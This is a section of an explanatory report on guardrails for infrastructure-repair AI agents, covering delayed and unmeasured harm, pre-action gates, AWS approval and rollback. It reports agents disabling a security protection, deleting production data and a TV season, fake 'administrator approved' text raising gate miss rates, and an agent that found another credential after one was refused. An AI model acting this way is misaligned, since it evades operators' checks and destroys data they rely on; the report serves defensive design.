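
### Slow harm and harm that no metric records

Some damage appears long after the check. In *InfraBench*, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a service worked after the repair, but only 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, such as removing leftover settings and closing the incident record, although only two tasks tested this. In one storage task, agents often restored the system's visible health but left a hidden limit on how fast a disk could recover its data, which might go unnoticed until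 the next disk failed.

Chen and colleagues' rule measures severity once, soon after the batch, so it would miss many side effects that raise no immediate alert, though they warn that such effects may go undetected without it. The guardrail should measure severity again after a restart, under heavy load and a few days later, and the undo records should last at least that long. Undoing a bad change still gets harder with time, because later changes may depend on it.

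Other damage does not show up in the metric. Two of the flagged commands in *InfraBench* switched off a security protection across a seven-machine storage system to get around a single faulty profile. The system could still work perfectly afterwards but be easier to attack. An agent that copied customer records to a public address would not slow any requests either. Undoing the copy could close the address but could not retrieve records that strangers had already downloaded.

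The metric can also miss harm when nobody is using the system yet. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server. No viewers were waiting for a response, so a guardrail on slow or failed requests would probably not have triggered.

| Harm | Example | Impact metric | Better protection |
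|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A deleted database and its backups | Triggers after the loss | Block or delay deletions; keep backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach |
| Slow | A repair that disappears at the next restart | Looks healthy at first | Test again later; keep undo records |
| Unrecorded | Leaked data, or a disabled security protection | Never triggers | Check the command itself; restrict access to sensitive data and settings |

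### What a check before the action can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out mathematically which rules can be enforced by a gate, a program that sees each of an agent's actions in advance and can block it. Even with perfect information, a gate can enforce only rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment, such as "Never pay a recipient more than $1,000 a day." The gate can enforce this rule by blocking the payment that would cross the limit.

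A gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment must eventually have a confirmation." If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that would have been confirmed.

The rule "If a deletion causes trouble, somebody must restore the data" has the same flaw as the confirmation rule. An operator can replace this promise of later repair with a condition that a gate can check and enforce before any deletion: "Delete nothing until a tested backup exists outside the agent's reach." STRATUS similarly refuses commands that have no known undo.

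Software can reliably check for a backup or a "production" label. Other checks, such as whether a message contains personal data, need judgement, and a language model that makes this judgement will sometimes be wrong. A stricter threshold misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Ray tested 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each model's threshold to meet a target for missed harmful instructions. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a target of 5%, every model had to block every instruction.

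The second result is probably due more to the small sample than to the models. Each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 harmful examples. Even if a model catches all of them, that is only enough to support a claim that it misses at most about one in 18 or 19, which is just above 5%. An operator who wants a stricter guarantee needs more examples of dangerous commands, which are scarce if the agent rarely repeats itself.

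The risk from a small miss rate also accumulates over many commands. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each dangerous command. A batch of 20 commands then has about a 1% chance of letting at least one dangerous command through, and 100 batches have a 63% chance.

Attackers can raise the miss rate. When Ray added a short text to each harmful instruction saying that an administrator had approved it, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 models. A repair agent reads logs and error messages that outsiders can partly write, so a gate should not accept claims of approval found in them.

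Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes containing hidden instructions meant to misdirect it. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was on. A more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on.

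An operator cannot predict how a gate will perform from recordings of an agent that ran without one, because the agent might respond to a blocked command by looking for another way to reach its goal. When PocketOS's agent was refused one credential, it found another. Tests should therefore continue after a command is blocked, and several blocked attempts at the same goal should stop the agent.

### Approval and rollback at AWS

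AWS sells an agent for this work, which it calls both DevOps Agent and Ops Agent. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts investigating automatically when an incident occurs, then proposes a plan to fix it. AWS says the plan includes steps to confirm that the fix worked and to reverse it if necessary. For changes the agent makes itself, AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it will change and the rollback steps, and runs nothing until the customer approves.

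The technology company Classmethod tried this feature in August 2026 and reported in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that an operator had to approve every change. The customer sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions, and when a change runs, those permissions shrink to the operations just approved. A token restricted this way could not have deleted PocketOS's database unless someone had approved that deletion.

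Operators can require approval for every change without requiring it for every step. In *SREGym*, 60 to 72% of the agents' tool calls only read the state of the system, and these could run without approval, except for the few reads that can do damage.

AWS also describes a more automated arrangement. The agent passes its plan to a coding agent, which edits the customer's code and submits the change for review. The only human step is to approve the change, which is then deployed automatically.

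Approval works best against commands that are obviously dangerous. An engineer would probably have refused to delete a production database and its backups, but might well have approved the storage class with the Amazon driver, which looked like a sensible fix and failed only because the cluster used other disks. To catch and undo a mistake like that, the operator has to measure the effect of the change and be able to reverse it. If the agent also writes the rollback steps, one false belief about the system can make both the fix and the rollback fail, so the operator should record the earlier state independently and test the rollback before approving the change.
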